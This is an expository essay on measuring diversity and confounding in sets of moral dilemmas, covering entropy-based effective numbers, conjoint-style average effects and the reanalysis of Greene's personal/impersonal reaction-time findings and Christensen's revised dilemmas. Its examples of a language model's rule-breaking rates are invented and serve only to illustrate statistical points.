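Jost measures diversity by converting entropy into an effective number, which is the number of equally common species that would have the same entropy. He warns against using entropy itself as the measure. A habitat with sixteen equally common species is surely twice as diverse as one with eight, but its entropy is only a third higher, at 4 bits instead of 3. For an entropy of H bits, the effective number is 2^H. The 200 dilemmas have an entropy of 1.47 bits, which gives 2^1.47 = 2.8 effective cells out of a possible 4.

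Jost also gives a more general formula, (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)), in which q sets how much common cells count. Setting q to 0 counts the occupied cells, which gives 4 for the 200 dilemmas and hides the skew completely. Setting q to 2 favours common cells and gives 2.4. As q approaches 1, the formula weights each cell by its frequency and gives the 2.8 derived from entropy. Weighting by frequency is a sensible default, but only the table of counts shows which cells are rare.

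Mutual information measures how far two features overlap, as the number of bits by which knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other. It equals the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, which here is 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits. Learning the relationship therefore reduces uncertainty about the stakes from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. If the features were independent, the mutual information would be zero.

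Jost does a similar calculation for habitats, which splits the entropy of a region into an average within each site and a remainder between sites. If the close-victim dilemmas and the stranger dilemmas count as two sites, the remainder is the 0.53 bits, or 2^0.53 = 1.44 effective sites. The number of effective sites would be 1 if both groups had the same mix of stakes, and 2 if they had no level of stakes in common.

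When each feature has two levels, a correlation is a simpler measure of the same overlap. A close victim is coded as 1 and a stranger as 0, and high stakes as 1 and low stakes as 0. The share of dilemmas with both codes at 1 is 0.45, but it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the features were independent. Dividing the difference of 0.2 by the product of the two standard deviations (0.5 × 0.5) gives a correlation of 0.8.

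Converting to effective numbers matters more as the number of features grows. Under the levels suggested earlier, excluding "unstated", seven of the eight features have three levels and intention has two, which makes 4,374 cells. A set of 200 dilemmas can fill at most 200 cells, or under 5%. Its joint entropy could still reach 7.6 of a possible 12.1 bits, so a researcher who reported that ratio could claim 63% of the maximum diversity.

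No set of practical size will fill 4,374 cells evenly, so a researcher would do better to examine features in pairs. Eight features make 28 pairs. A table for two features with three levels each has nine cells, so the 200 dilemmas would average about 22 per cell. Designs called orthogonal arrays can balance every pair without filling all 4,374 cells. Tables of pairs would have been enough to reveal the interaction between personal force and intention that Greene and colleagues found. A researcher who suspects that three features interact needs a table that combines all three.

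### Ordered levels and distance

Entropy ignores the order of a feature's levels and the distance between them. If half the dilemmas in a set have minor stakes and half have serious stakes, the set's entropy is 1 bit. Replacing the serious dilemmas with grave ones doesn't change the entropy, though most people would say the new set covers a wider range.

Rao's quadratic entropy takes distance into account. According to *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, it dates from 1982 and was a measure of diversity in biological populations. The formula is

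Q = Σ d p p′

where p and p′ are the shares of two levels, d is the distance between them, and the sum covers every ordered pair of levels. Chiu and Chao (2014), in *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition*, interpret Q as the average distance between two individuals drawn at random. If every pair of different levels is at distance 1, Q is simply the chance that two draws differ. *Dimensions of biodiversity loss*, a study of European bees, uses Q in this way to measure species diversity, then substitutes distances based on the bees' traits or their ancestry to measure other kinds of diversity.

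A researcher measuring stakes might set the distance from minor to serious at 0.5, from serious to grave at 0.5, and from minor to grave at 1. The set that is half minor and half serious then has Q = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the set that is half minor and half grave has Q = 0.5, which matches the intuition that a set with a wider range is more diverse. Q is useful alongside entropy but misleading on its own. A set divided equally among all three levels has a Q of only 0.44, so someone who tried to maximise Q would delete every dilemma at the serious level.

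Q can also stay the same when features are confounded. Suppose the distance between two dilemmas is the share of their labels that differ, which is 0.5 if they differ in only relationship or only stakes and 1 if they differ in both. The 200 dilemmas then have a Q of 0.5. A set with 50 dilemmas in each cell also has a Q of 0.5, and so does a set with 100 close, high-stakes dilemmas and 100 low-stakes dilemmas about strangers. Because this distance is a sum over features, its average depends only on the label totals for each feature, not on how the features combine.

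Chiu and Chao describe other faults in Q. For example, pooling two equally diverse communities with no species in common should double the diversity, but Q does not double. They convert Q into effective numbers, as Jost does with entropy. *The Vendi Score* (2022) uses a different method to calculate an effective number that allows for similarity. It arranges the similarities between items in a matrix, weights them by frequency, and applies the entropy formula to the matrix's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how many independent directions it contains). If all items are completely dissimilar, the result is the ordinary effective number. If similarity is defined as 1 minus the distance used above, the score is 2.35 for the 200 dilemmas and 2.83 for the balanced set, so it does respond to the skew.

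The weakness of averages may also affect the usual measures of diversity in text. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures. They tested whether each measure rose with variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the texts cover them) and disparity (how different they are). For each component, they built a series of five 10,000-item datasets in which only that component increased. Mean pairwise distance, the most commonly used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. It is almost the same calculation as Q, with every text counted as its own category.

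These three components are a useful checklist for moral features. The number of occupied cells measures variety, entropy adds balance, and Q adds disparity. But Su and colleagues used Wikipedia topics as their categories for natural text, so their results do not show whether any embedding measure would detect that the dilemmas about relatives all have high stakes.

### What the overlap costs

A researcher can still estimate the effect of relationship from the 200 dilemmas by comparing close victims with strangers at the same level of stakes, but each comparison depends on a group of only ten dilemmas.

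For now, this calculation assumes an additive model, in which a close victim changes the answer by the same amount at both levels of stakes. The difference between the average answers of two groups has variance s²(1/a + 1/b), where s² is the variance of answers within a cell and a and b are the group sizes. With 90 close victims and 10 strangers at high stakes, that is s²(1/90 + 1/10) = s²/9. The low-stakes comparison has the same variance, and averaging the two independent estimates halves it to s²/18. A balanced set of n dilemmas has n/4 in each cell, and the same steps give 4s²/n. The two variances are equal when n is 72, so the 200 dilemmas estimate the effect of relationship only as precisely as 72 balanced ones would.

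A standard shortcut gives the same figure. *A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression* (Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen, 1998) shows that correlation between features raises the required sample by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, the 200 dilemmas are as informative as 200 × (1 − 0.8²) = 72 dilemmas with uncorrelated features. In the paper's example, a study of post-traumatic stress disorder among Vietnam veterans, ρ² was only 0.1, and the required sample rose from 905 to 1,005.

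With more than two features, ρ is a multiple correlation, which measures how well all the other features together predict the one of interest. The relationship feature could have a modest correlation with each of the other seven and still be highly predictable from all seven together. Pairwise correlations would not show how much this reduces precision, so a researcher should also calculate ρ for each feature.

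A rare level makes comparisons less precise even without confounding. When one group is k times as large as the other, Hsieh and colleagues give (k + 1)²/(4k) as the factor by which the total sample must grow to match the precision of an even split. If a set had 180 dilemmas with strangers as victims and 20 with close victims, and the same mix of stakes in both groups, k would be 9 and the factor 2.78. The 200 dilemmas would then be about as precise for comparing the two groups as 72 dilemmas split evenly.

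These figures assume that answers vary by the same amount in every cell. Hsieh and colleagues derived the correlation factor for linear models and used simulations to check it for yes/no outcomes, where the variation depends on the rate of "yes" answers. The correction is usually small, and it doesn't account for wrong labels, which can bias the estimate itself.

### How a skewed set inflates a difference

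The loss of precision is a lesser problem than a wrong answer, which the researcher gets by ignoring stakes altogether. Suppose a language model must follow a rule that employees report every theft, and breaking the rule spares the person who would suffer from the report. The model breaks it at these rates, which are also invented:

| | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Close victim | 70% | 15% |
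| Stranger | 40% | 10% |

The true effect of closeness is 30 percentage points at high stakes and 5 points at low stakes. In the 200 dilemmas, the model breaks the rule 64.5% of the time for close victims (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 15) and 13% for strangers (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10). The raw gap is 51.5 points, far larger than the true effect at either level.

The excess comes from stakes. If the stranger dilemmas had the same mix of stakes as the close-victim dilemmas, the model would break the rule for strangers 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 37% of the time. Closeness would then account for 27.5 points of the gap, and the difference in stakes for the other 24. If the close-victim dilemmas instead had the strangers' mix, closeness would account for only 7.5 points and stakes for 44. The data support both divisions equally well, so how much of the gap is due to closeness depends on the mix of stakes chosen for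 the comparison.

The same set exaggerates the effect of stakes. The model breaks the rule in 67% of the high-stakes dilemmas and 10.5% of the low-stakes ones, a gap of 56.5 percentage points. It breaks the rule 60 points more often in dilemmas with a close victim and high stakes than in those with a stranger and low stakes, but adding the raw gaps for closeness and stakes would give 108 points.

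A model that ignored relationship could still appear to favour relatives. If it broke the rule in 70% of high-stakes dilemmas and 10% of low-stakes ones, regardless of who would suffer, then across the 200 dilemmas it would break the rule in 64% of cases with close victims and 16% of cases with strangers. An evaluator might wrongly report a 48-point bias towards family.

### The average effect depends on the other features

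Researchers avoid these errors by making the features independent. Social scientists do this in conjoint analysis, a type of survey that asks people to choose between descriptions with randomly varied attributes, such as profiles of two election candidates. They usually report the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in choices caused by changing one attribute, averaged over the distribution of the other attributes in the design.

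For the rule-breaking model, the AMCE of a close victim is the average of 30 and 5, weighted by the share of dilemmas at each level of stakes. If half of the dilemmas have high stakes, it is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 points. If nine tenths do, it is 27.5 points. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model on well-designed dilemma sets, both with relationship independent of stakes, and publish effects that differ by 10 points.

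*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) shows that the AMCE changes between two distributions when the feature of interest interacts with other features whose distributions differ. In the example, the interaction is 25 points (30 minus 5) and the share of high-stakes dilemmas differs by 0.4, so the AMCE changes by 25 × 0.4 = 10 points. If closeness had the same effect at both levels of stakes, the mix of stakes would not affect the AMCE.

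A review of 59 conjoint articles in political science found that 88% used a uniform distribution, in which every level of an attribute is equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for the distribution they used. Uniform distributions can produce very unrealistic profiles. In Ono and Burden's experiment on candidate gender, two thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, but of 296 actual Republican legislators, one counted as pro-choice and two as neutral.

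Ono and Burden's 1,583 respondents each compared ten pairs of candidates described by 13 attributes. When attribute values were drawn uniformly, being a woman made almost no difference to candidates for Congress (−0.09 percentage points). When de la Cuesta and colleagues gave the profiles the characteristics of actual legislators, the effect became −1.98 points with the Republican distribution and +5.69 with the Democratic one. The near-zero average had hidden a disadvantage under the first distribution and an advantage under the second. For presidential candidates the effect hardly changed, because gender interacted little with the other attributes.

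These figures come from simulations. Ono and Burden had collected their answers with uniform profiles, so de la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a statistical model to those answers and simulated the results of a more realistic design. They also adjusted the original data directly. For congressional and presidential candidates together, the adjusted estimate was −2.87 points with the Republican distribution and +2.84 with the Democratic one, but both 95% confidence intervals included zero. The reversal between parties is therefore less certain than it appears in the simulations, though the argument about averages does not depend on it.

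No single attribute explained the change for Democratic candidates. Party accounted for less than a fifth of it, and the candidate's position on defence for about 1.6 points. The rest came from many small contributions. So matching dilemma sets on stakes alone may not be enough if closeness also interacts with reversibility, roles and other features.

The paper's other example bears on the label "unstated". In an experiment by Peterson, voters always learned a candidate's party, but the number of other facts varied. De la Cuesta and colleagues estimated that belonging to the voter's own party raised support by about 62 points if each other fact appeared 20% of the time, and by 38 points if each appeared 80% of the time. Most of the drop came from showing the candidates' positions on abortion and spending, probably because voters who didn't see those positions used the party to guess them.

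Short dilemmas may have a similar effect, because a language model that reads about a brother may infer high stakes from the relationship alone. The measured effect of "family" would then include whatever the model associates with family. Two sets with identical counts for relationship could therefore produce different AMCEs if the dilemmas in one set give less detail.

### Empty, extreme and rare cells

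A researcher can't estimate the effect of a level that is missing from the set, or of a feature that never varies. If only one combination of levels is missing, the researcher can estimate its rate by assuming that the features' effects add, but that assumption may be badly wrong. Suppose the 200 dilemmas had no close victims at high stakes. The additive estimate from the other three cells would be 40 + 15 − 10 = 45%, but the true rate is 70%.

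In the worst case, the set consists of 100 dilemmas with close victims and high stakes and 100 with strangers and low stakes. The correlation is then 1, so the formula for the effective number of dilemmas gives 200 × (1 − 1) = 0, and nobody can use the set to separate the two features. Reweighting cannot help either, because the weights that de la Cuesta and colleagues use divide by the probability of each combination in the design, which is zero here for two of the four combinations.

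A level can also be too extreme to be informative. Suppose a researcher adds dilemmas in which the person reported would face execution, and the model breaks the rule 98% of the time for strangers and 99% for close victims. The gap is only one point, but the model may give closeness as much weight as before, since the rate has almost no room to rise. If the set has equal numbers of dilemmas at all three levels of stakes, its AMCE for closeness falls from 17.5 points to (5 + 30 + 1)/3 = 12. Its effective number of cells rises from 4 to 6, so it looks more diverse even though the effect of closeness is barely detectable in a third of its dilemmas.

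Odds make the comparison fairer. A close victim multiplies the odds of breaking the rule by 1.6 at low stakes, 3.5 at high stakes and 2.0 when the penalty is execution, so on this scale the effect is larger with execution than at low stakes. But distinguishing 98% from 99% with any confidence would take more than a thousand dilemmas in each group. A small pilot can show which levels push nearly all answers to one end, and the researcher can then moderate them or keep only a few.

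Rare cells also make failure rates hard to estimate. If a model breaks the rule in 18 of 90 dilemmas, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 13% to 29%. If it breaks the rule in 2 of 10, the observed rate is still 20%, but the interval runs from about 6% to 51%. Passing all ten would also be weak evidence that the model reliably follows the rule, since a model that fails a quarter of dilemmas of that type still has about a 6% chance of doing so.

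Asking the same ten questions repeatedly doesn't make up for having only ten dilemmas. A hundred answers to each would show precisely how the model handles those ten stories, but the stories may share some peculiarity, such as a sympathetic nurse. The researcher usually wants to know how the model handles dilemmas of that type in general, and that requires a larger number of different dilemmas.

### Uniform or matched to real cases

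A researcher who can choose the distribution can either cover all levels equally or match the cases of interest, depending on what the results are for. If a hospital wants to know how an assistant will treat its own staff, and nine tenths of its cases have high stakes, the relevant effect of closeness is 27.5 points. The uniform figure of 17.5 points gives every level of stakes equal weight, so it would understate the effect across the hospital's cases.

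The cases of interest are much harder to identify for a general test of moral judgment. De la Cuesta and colleagues could consult public records about legislators, but the paper's appendix still describes many compromises. They used a politician's margin of victory as a proxy for popularity and committee seats as a proxy for expertise, and they kept a uniform distribution for character traits because those were too subjective. Nobody keeps comparable records of moral dilemmas. Reddit users post many dilemmas, but only ones they are willing to discuss with strangers.

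Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, who introduced the AMCE in 2014, advised using the uniform distribution unless there was a strong substantive reason to choose another. The uniform distribution also gives rare situations enough dilemmas to study. This matters in safety testing because a failure may do the most harm in a situation that makes up one case in a thousand, and a matched set of 200 would probably not contain that situation.

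But uniformity depends on how the researcher defines the levels. If an annotation scheme divides high stakes into "serious" and "grave", a uniform set will have high stakes in two thirds of its dilemmas. If the rates are the same for serious and grave cases, the AMCE of closeness rises from 17.5 to 21.7 points only because of the extra label. A uniform set can also include combinations that make no sense, such as a stranger to whom the decision-maker has a parent's duties. Conjoint researchers often exclude impossible profiles, such as doctors without a degree, but the remaining distribution can still be far from realistic.

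De la Cuesta and colleagues offer two compromises that suit dilemma sets. One is to vary each feature independently, at the frequency it has in the target cases. This requires knowing only how often each feature occurs, and it gives the right average as long as no three features interact. The other is to keep the feature of interest uniform and have the rest match the target cases. In the example, both produce the same set if half of the target cases involve a close victim, with 90 close victims and 90 strangers at high stakes and 10 of each at low stakes.

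The table below compares this matched set with the uniform set and the original skewed set, each containing 200 dilemmas. It gives approximate 95% margins of error for the effect of closeness, calculated from the invented rates after weighting the results to the mix of stakes in each column.

| Set | Half high stakes (true effect 17.5) | Nine tenths high stakes (true effect 27.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed (90, 10, 10, 90) | ±20 points | ±29 points |
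| Uniform (50 in each cell) | ±11 points | ±17 points |
| Matched (90, 90, 10, 10) | ±16 points | ±13 points |

The skewed set gives the least precise estimates for both purposes, and both estimates are consistent with an effect of zero. The uniform and matched sets are each better for the purpose they were made for and adequate for the other. Confounding therefore harms the estimates more here than the choice between uniform and matched distributions does.

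For a set that many researchers will use for different purposes, the uniform version is the better choice, because they can reweight the results to whatever mix of cases they care about. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend calculating the effective sample size in advance, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Reweighting reduces it moderately. For example, reweighting the uniform set to nine tenths high stakes leaves an effective size of 122 out of 200. Published results should also give the effect at each level of stakes. If closeness adds 5 points at low stakes and 30 at high stakes, readers can use those two figures to work out the average for any mix, but they can't recover them from the average of 17.5 alone.

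## Greene's personal and impersonal dilemmas: a few items behind a general finding

In one of the best-known experiments in moral psychology, Greene et al. (2001) scanned people's brains while they answered a set of dilemmas. The paper, *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, reported that people took longer to approve of direct, physical harm than to condemn it. Eight years later, another group showed that this difference came from a few cases in the set that were hardly dilemmas.

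The experiment tested a theory that people reach moral judgments by two processes. According to the theory, automatic emotional responses drive deontological judgments, which reject some acts, such as the push in the footbridge case, even when they would do the most good. The theory also holds that slower, deliberate reasoning drives utilitarian judgments, which favour whatever saves the most lives.

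### Sorting the dilemmas

Comparing the switch and footbridge cases would be simplest, but brain-scan data are too noisy to compare just two dilemmas. Greene et al. needed one group of dilemmas like the footbridge and another like the switch. Greene (2009) later explained in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that they didn't know which features separated the two cases, so they made a guess.

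Two coders independently checked each moral dilemma against three criteria. A dilemma counted as "personal" if the action could reasonably be expected to cause serious bodily harm, if the harm would fall on a particular person or on members of a particular group, and if it would not result from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Every other moral dilemma counted as "impersonal".

Three yes/no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and seven of them led to the label "impersonal". The impersonal group therefore included both the switch case, in which someone dies, and a case about keeping the money from a lost wallet, in which nobody gets hurt. The personal dilemmas all had the same three answers but differed in other ways.

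| Personal dilemma | Victim | Lives saved | Would the victim die anyway? | Is the decision-maker's life at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley | Stranger | Five | No | No |
| Smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a hiding place | Own child | The decision-maker and several others | Yes | Yes |
| Push a hated boss off a building to be rid of him | Boss | None | No | No |

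Greene et al. called the distinction a "first cut," and in 2009 Greene and other colleagues replaced it with the narrower feature of personal force.

### The reaction times

Each of the two experiments had nine participants and 60 dilemmas, some of them non-moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. The reaction times come from the second experiment. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, counts 22 personal, 19 impersonal and 20 non-moral dilemmas in that experiment, one more than the paper's total of 60. Participants read each dilemma at their own pace and pressed a button to judge the proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

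If personal dilemmas trigger an automatic emotional "no", anyone who answers "appropriate" has to overcome it, and that should take time. Greene et al. compared this to the Stroop task, in which people struggle to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. They predicted that people would be slow to answer "appropriate" in personal dilemmas but not in the others.

The results seemed to confirm this. In personal dilemmas, people took 6.8 seconds on average to answer "appropriate" and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate". The two answers did not differ significantly in speed for impersonal or non-moral dilemmas.

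Greene et al. did consider one way their choice of dilemmas might have produced the result. People may be slow to give an unusual answer, and few people approve of pushing the man. So for the second experiment they added personal dilemmas where most people approve, including the crying baby. These approvals were also slow. But Greene et al. compared them with disapprovals in personal dilemmas where most people disapprove, which presumably included quick rejections of cases like the hated boss. The check therefore addressed the concern about unusual answers, but it could not show whether some dilemmas were too easy.

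### Looking at single dilemmas

McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reexamined the same reaction times in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*. They began with an item analysis, which examines each dilemma separately instead of averaging all those with the same label. They found that a few dilemmas produced the effect. In these dilemmas, the harm had no convincing utilitarian justification, and participants rejected it quickly.

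Next, McGuire and colleagues removed the dilemmas that fewer than 5% of participants approved of. Moore, Lee and colleagues (2011) describe this step in *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*. In a sample of nine, one approval is 11%, so this rule would remove only dilemmas that nobody approved of.

Finally, they repeated the original analysis on the remaining dilemmas. Approving of a personal harm no longer took significantly longer than condemning it, so the original difference of 1.8 seconds had depended on the removed cases. People took longer to answer personal dilemmas than impersonal ones, whichever answer they gave.

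A calculation with invented figures shows that easy cases can create such a gap. Suppose a set has ten real dilemmas and ten easy cases. Participants split evenly on the real dilemmas and take 7 seconds whichever answer they give. They all answer "inappropriate" to the easy cases and take 4 seconds. All the "appropriate" answers then come from real dilemmas and average 7 seconds. Two thirds of the "inappropriate" answers come from easy cases, so the "inappropriate" answers average (7 + 4 + 4)/3 = 5 seconds. The gap is 2 seconds, although no dilemma takes longer to approve than to condemn.

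Berker recommends calculating the difference between the two answers for each dilemma and then averaging those differences. In the invented set, every real dilemma has a difference of zero. The easy cases have no approvals to compare, so the calculation excludes them.

The pattern that remained after the reanalysis is also hard to interpret. People took longer over personal dilemmas, which is surprising if these dilemmas trigger a fast emotional response. But Moore and colleagues point out that the personal dilemmas in the original set were longer and more complex than the impersonal ones, so the extra time may be due to the texts rather than moral thinking.

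### What Greene conceded and what he defended

In his reply, Greene accepted that the reaction-time effect was an artifact and that the data did not support his theory. He already knew of the problem because the psychologist Liane Young had done a similar reanalysis and told him about it. Her discovery was one reason he and his colleagues ran a new experiment, published in 2008.

But he argued that McGuire and colleagues had confused the theory that emotion and reasoning compete in moral judgment with the personal/impersonal distinction, which is a guess about which features provoke the emotion. The theory could be right even if the distinction is wrong, because the footbridge case might provoke emotion through intention, physical contact or something else.

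The 2008 experiment used only "high-conflict" personal dilemmas, in which the harm has a clear utilitarian justification and people disagree about the answer. Participants answered some of them while doing a second task meant to distract them. The second task slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones, as one would expect if only utilitarian judgments depend on deliberate reasoning. The pattern also held in an item analysis, though less strongly.

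Greene also cited evidence from other methods. In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), his group had found more activity in a brain region associated with cognitive control when people gave utilitarian answers to difficult personal dilemmas. In another study, patients with damage to a region involved in emotion made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as healthy people.

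This is a fair defence of the theory, but some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. Two of the studies Greene cites used only the switch and footbridge cases, so they can't show whether their results apply to other dilemmas. Berker adds that in the 2004 study, utilitarian answers also came with more activity in a brain region associated with emotion. Greene (2010) replies in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* that this region is involved in many other mental tasks and that the finding was one of 43, many of them hard to interpret.

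The reply also left open why utilitarian judgments don't take longer if they need extra reasoning. In the 2008 experiment, Greene and his colleagues found that participants who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than other answers, while those who rarely did gave them more slowly.

*Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* offers a more general explanation based on five data sets. The model gives each person a score for how much they tend to give utilitarian answers and each dilemma a score for how strongly it discourages them. People take longest when the two scores match, and both answers then take equally long. An answer is also slow when the model predicts that the person is unlikely to give it. On this account, an average response time for all personal or all impersonal dilemmas combines many different matches between person and dilemma.

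### A set of matched pairs

Moore and colleagues tested the personal/impersonal distinction on a better-controlled set, which two of them had used in an earlier study. It has 24 stories in which killing one person would save several others. Each story has a personal and an impersonal ending, which differ in length by at most two words, and each participant saw only one of them. In one story, a submarine crew can get air only by opening a hatch that will crush an unconscious colleague. The decision-maker shoves the hatch open in the personal ending and releases it with a switch in the impersonal one.

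An item analysis of the earlier data still supported the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas. Approval was significantly lower for the personal endings (p = .02), and 20 of the 24 stories showed a difference in this direction. The result held whichever story the researchers left out. Participants also answered personal dilemmas faster, the reverse of what McGuire and colleagues had found in the original set. The difference in speed was less robust, holding in only 75% of the checks that left out a story.

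Moore and colleagues then gave the set to 35 students at Princeton and 41 in Hong Kong. The stories also differed in whether the killing would save the decision-maker's own life and whether the victim would die anyway. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to approval, calculated from the published averages.

| Feature | United States | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal instead of personal harm | 10 | 12.5 |
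| Saves the decision-maker as well as others | 14 | 8 |
| Victim would die anyway | 18 | 12 |

The original coders' questions did not cover self-interest or whether the victim would die anyway, yet both features had effects about as large as the personal/impersonal distinction. If either feature was more common in one of the two groups of dilemmas used in 2001, that imbalance could have changed the results. The comparison in the table is not quite even, though, because Moore and colleagues changed the type of harm within each story, while the other two features differed between stories. Peculiarities of individual stories could therefore have more influence on the measured effects of those two features.

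The group also looked for signs that utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas involve more mental conflict. Average response times can hide this, so they separated typical times from the long tail of slow answers, which some psychologists link to resolving conflict. In the earlier data, the tail component was 1.92 seconds for approvals of personal harm and 1.50 for disapprovals. The Princeton students showed a similar difference, but in Hong Kong it was smaller and not statistically significant. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors in both the earlier data and the Princeton sample, based on the published standard errors. This is suggestive evidence for the theory, but far weaker than the 1.8-second gap once seemed to provide.

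Even in matched pairs, the personal/impersonal label can cover several features. In another story, a rowboat can't hold all three children who have fallen into icy water. In the personal version, the decision-maker throws one child out of the boat to make room for another, while in the impersonal version, they row away and leave the third child behind. The submarine pair changes how the decision-maker kills someone, but the rowboat pair changes killing to letting die, so an average over both pairs can't show which change matters. Christensen and colleagues tried to separate such features when they revised the older dilemmas in 2014.

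### Dilemmas as a sample

Researchers test a sample of people to learn about people in general, so statistical models treat participants as "random effects", meaning draws from a larger population that vary around an average. Greene et al. did this for participants but not for dilemmas. Their test could therefore support a claim about how other people would answer the same dilemmas, but not about personal dilemmas in general. Berker called the analysis statistically invalid. Greene objected that the test was standard, but agreed that an item analysis would have revealed the problem.

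To see what the omission costs, suppose that n participants each answer m personal and m impersonal dilemmas. If the label affects everyone equally, the difference between the two average response times has variance

2σ_d²/m + 2σ_e²/(mn)

where σ_d² is the variance between dilemmas with the same label and σ_e² is the remaining variance of single answers. An analysis that ignores differences between dilemmas leaves out the first term. With 20 dilemmas per label, nine participants, and standard deviations of 1.5 seconds between dilemmas and 2 seconds for single answers, the true standard error is 0.52 seconds, but this analysis would report 0.21.

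Adding participants makes the mistake worse, because with 1,000 of them the reported standard error falls to 0.02 seconds while the true one stays above 0.47. Only new dilemmas reduce the first term, so giving a language model the same dilemmas many times doesn't help either.

Greene wrote in 2010 that no single test could treat both participants and dilemmas as random if each participant answers each dilemma once. Mixed-effects models can do this by estimating both kinds of variation together. If such a model includes a separate average response time for each dilemma, it attributes the quick answers about the hated boss to that dilemma, not to disapproval in general. The model should also let the effect under study vary between dilemmas, since people may approve slowly in one and quickly in another.

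Random effects cannot correct for a badly mixed set, however. The usual models assume that the dilemmas under a label vary around one average, but the personal group of 2001 mixed hard choices with cases that had an obvious answer. Such a model may give a wide margin of error, but it won't show the reason. Feature labels could have revealed the problem before scanning began. A scheme that also records the harm of not acting would list five deaths for the footbridge case and none for the hated boss case.

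## Features labelled by people: Christensen's 46 dilemmas, Knutson's vignettes and MoCa

People have labelled the features of moral stories in different ways. Christensen and colleagues (2014) revised the older dilemmas, writing each one to fit fixed categories. In *Behavioral norms for condensed moral vignettes*, Knutson, Krueger and colleagues (2010) asked readers to rate short accounts of real events on numerical scales. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected stories from earlier experiments and kept the original researchers' moral labels. The method affects how easy it is to detect a wrong label and whether the labels can be used to count features.

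### Four labels for 46 dilemmas

Christensen and colleagues began with Moore and colleagues' 24 stories, each in two versions. They dropped one story because it depends on unlikely acrobatics, which left 46 dilemmas. In each, the participant can kill someone to save a larger group, or do nothing and let the group die. The set leaves out theft and lying because these may seem trivial to someone who has just read about a killing.

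Every dilemma has one of two levels on each of four features.

| Feature | Levels | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Personal or impersonal | Does the decision-maker carry out the harm herself, or only start a process that then causes it? |
| Benefit recipient | Self or other | Does the killing save the decision-maker's own life as well as other people's? |
| Evitability | Avoidable or inevitable | Would the victim have lived if nobody had acted? |
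| Intention | Means or side effect | Does the victim's death save the others, or does something else save them? |

Greene and colleagues define personal force by the use of muscle, which excludes guns and levers. Christensen and colleagues instead define it by how actively the decision-maker has to take part in the harm, and argue that the use of an instrument doesn't decide the label by itself. This plausibly explains why killing by hand is harder than pressing a button, but labellers have to judge how much participation is enough.

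To label intention, they asked five questions about each dilemma: what the decision-maker does, why she does it, whether the victim dies directly from her action or through an independent mechanism, how the victim dies, and what saves the others. The question about an independent mechanism is nearly the same as the rule for personal force. If labellers give it much weight, they will tend to label impersonal killings as side effects, which would confound intention with personal force in the labels themselves. The article doesn't report agreement between independent labellers.

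Christensen and colleagues call side effects "accidental", which is misleading because the decision-maker knows about the death in advance. In one dilemma, she can put out a fire with an emergency system that will leave injured people without air.

They also removed some differences that the labels don't cover. In an older dilemma about a nuclear reactor, the potential victim was the foreman of a plant that the decision-maker suspected of breaking safety rules. In the new version, he bears no responsibility for the accident. They cut the assurance in two other stories that nobody would ever find out about the killing. Holding a feature constant is simpler than labelling it, but nobody can then use the set to study blame or secrecy.

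The number of people saved still varies (five to ten in some dilemmas, thousands in others), and Christensen and colleagues did not analyse its effect. This could distort the results for benefit recipient, because the group in danger may tend to be smaller when it includes the decision-maker, as with the passengers in a helicopter, than when it doesn't, as with a city threatened by a damaged reactor.

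### How evenly the dilemmas are spread

The table shows how many dilemmas combine each level of intention with each level of the other features.

| | Means | Side effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 16 | 7 | 23 |
| Impersonal | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Saves the decision-maker too | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Saves only others | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Avoidable death | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Inevitable death | 14 | 8 | 22 |

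In the older set, every personal killing was a means to an end, so nobody could fully separate the effects of force and intention. The newer set includes seven dilemmas in which a personal killing is not a means. The correlation between the two features is about 0.18, which reduces the set's effective size by only 3% according to the formula from Hsieh and colleagues.

The cells are much emptier when all four features are combined. Each feature has two levels, so there are 16 cells, with about three dilemmas each on average. Every cell has at least one dilemma, but the seven dilemmas with personal harm as a side effect are spread across four cells, so at least one of those cells has only one. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge the uneven numbers and explain that they were working with existing stories.

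In at least four of the 23 stories, the two versions differ in intention as well as personal force, since eleven impersonal versions involve a side effect and only seven personal ones do. A comparison meant to isolate personal force should exclude those stories.

### Effects that depend on other features

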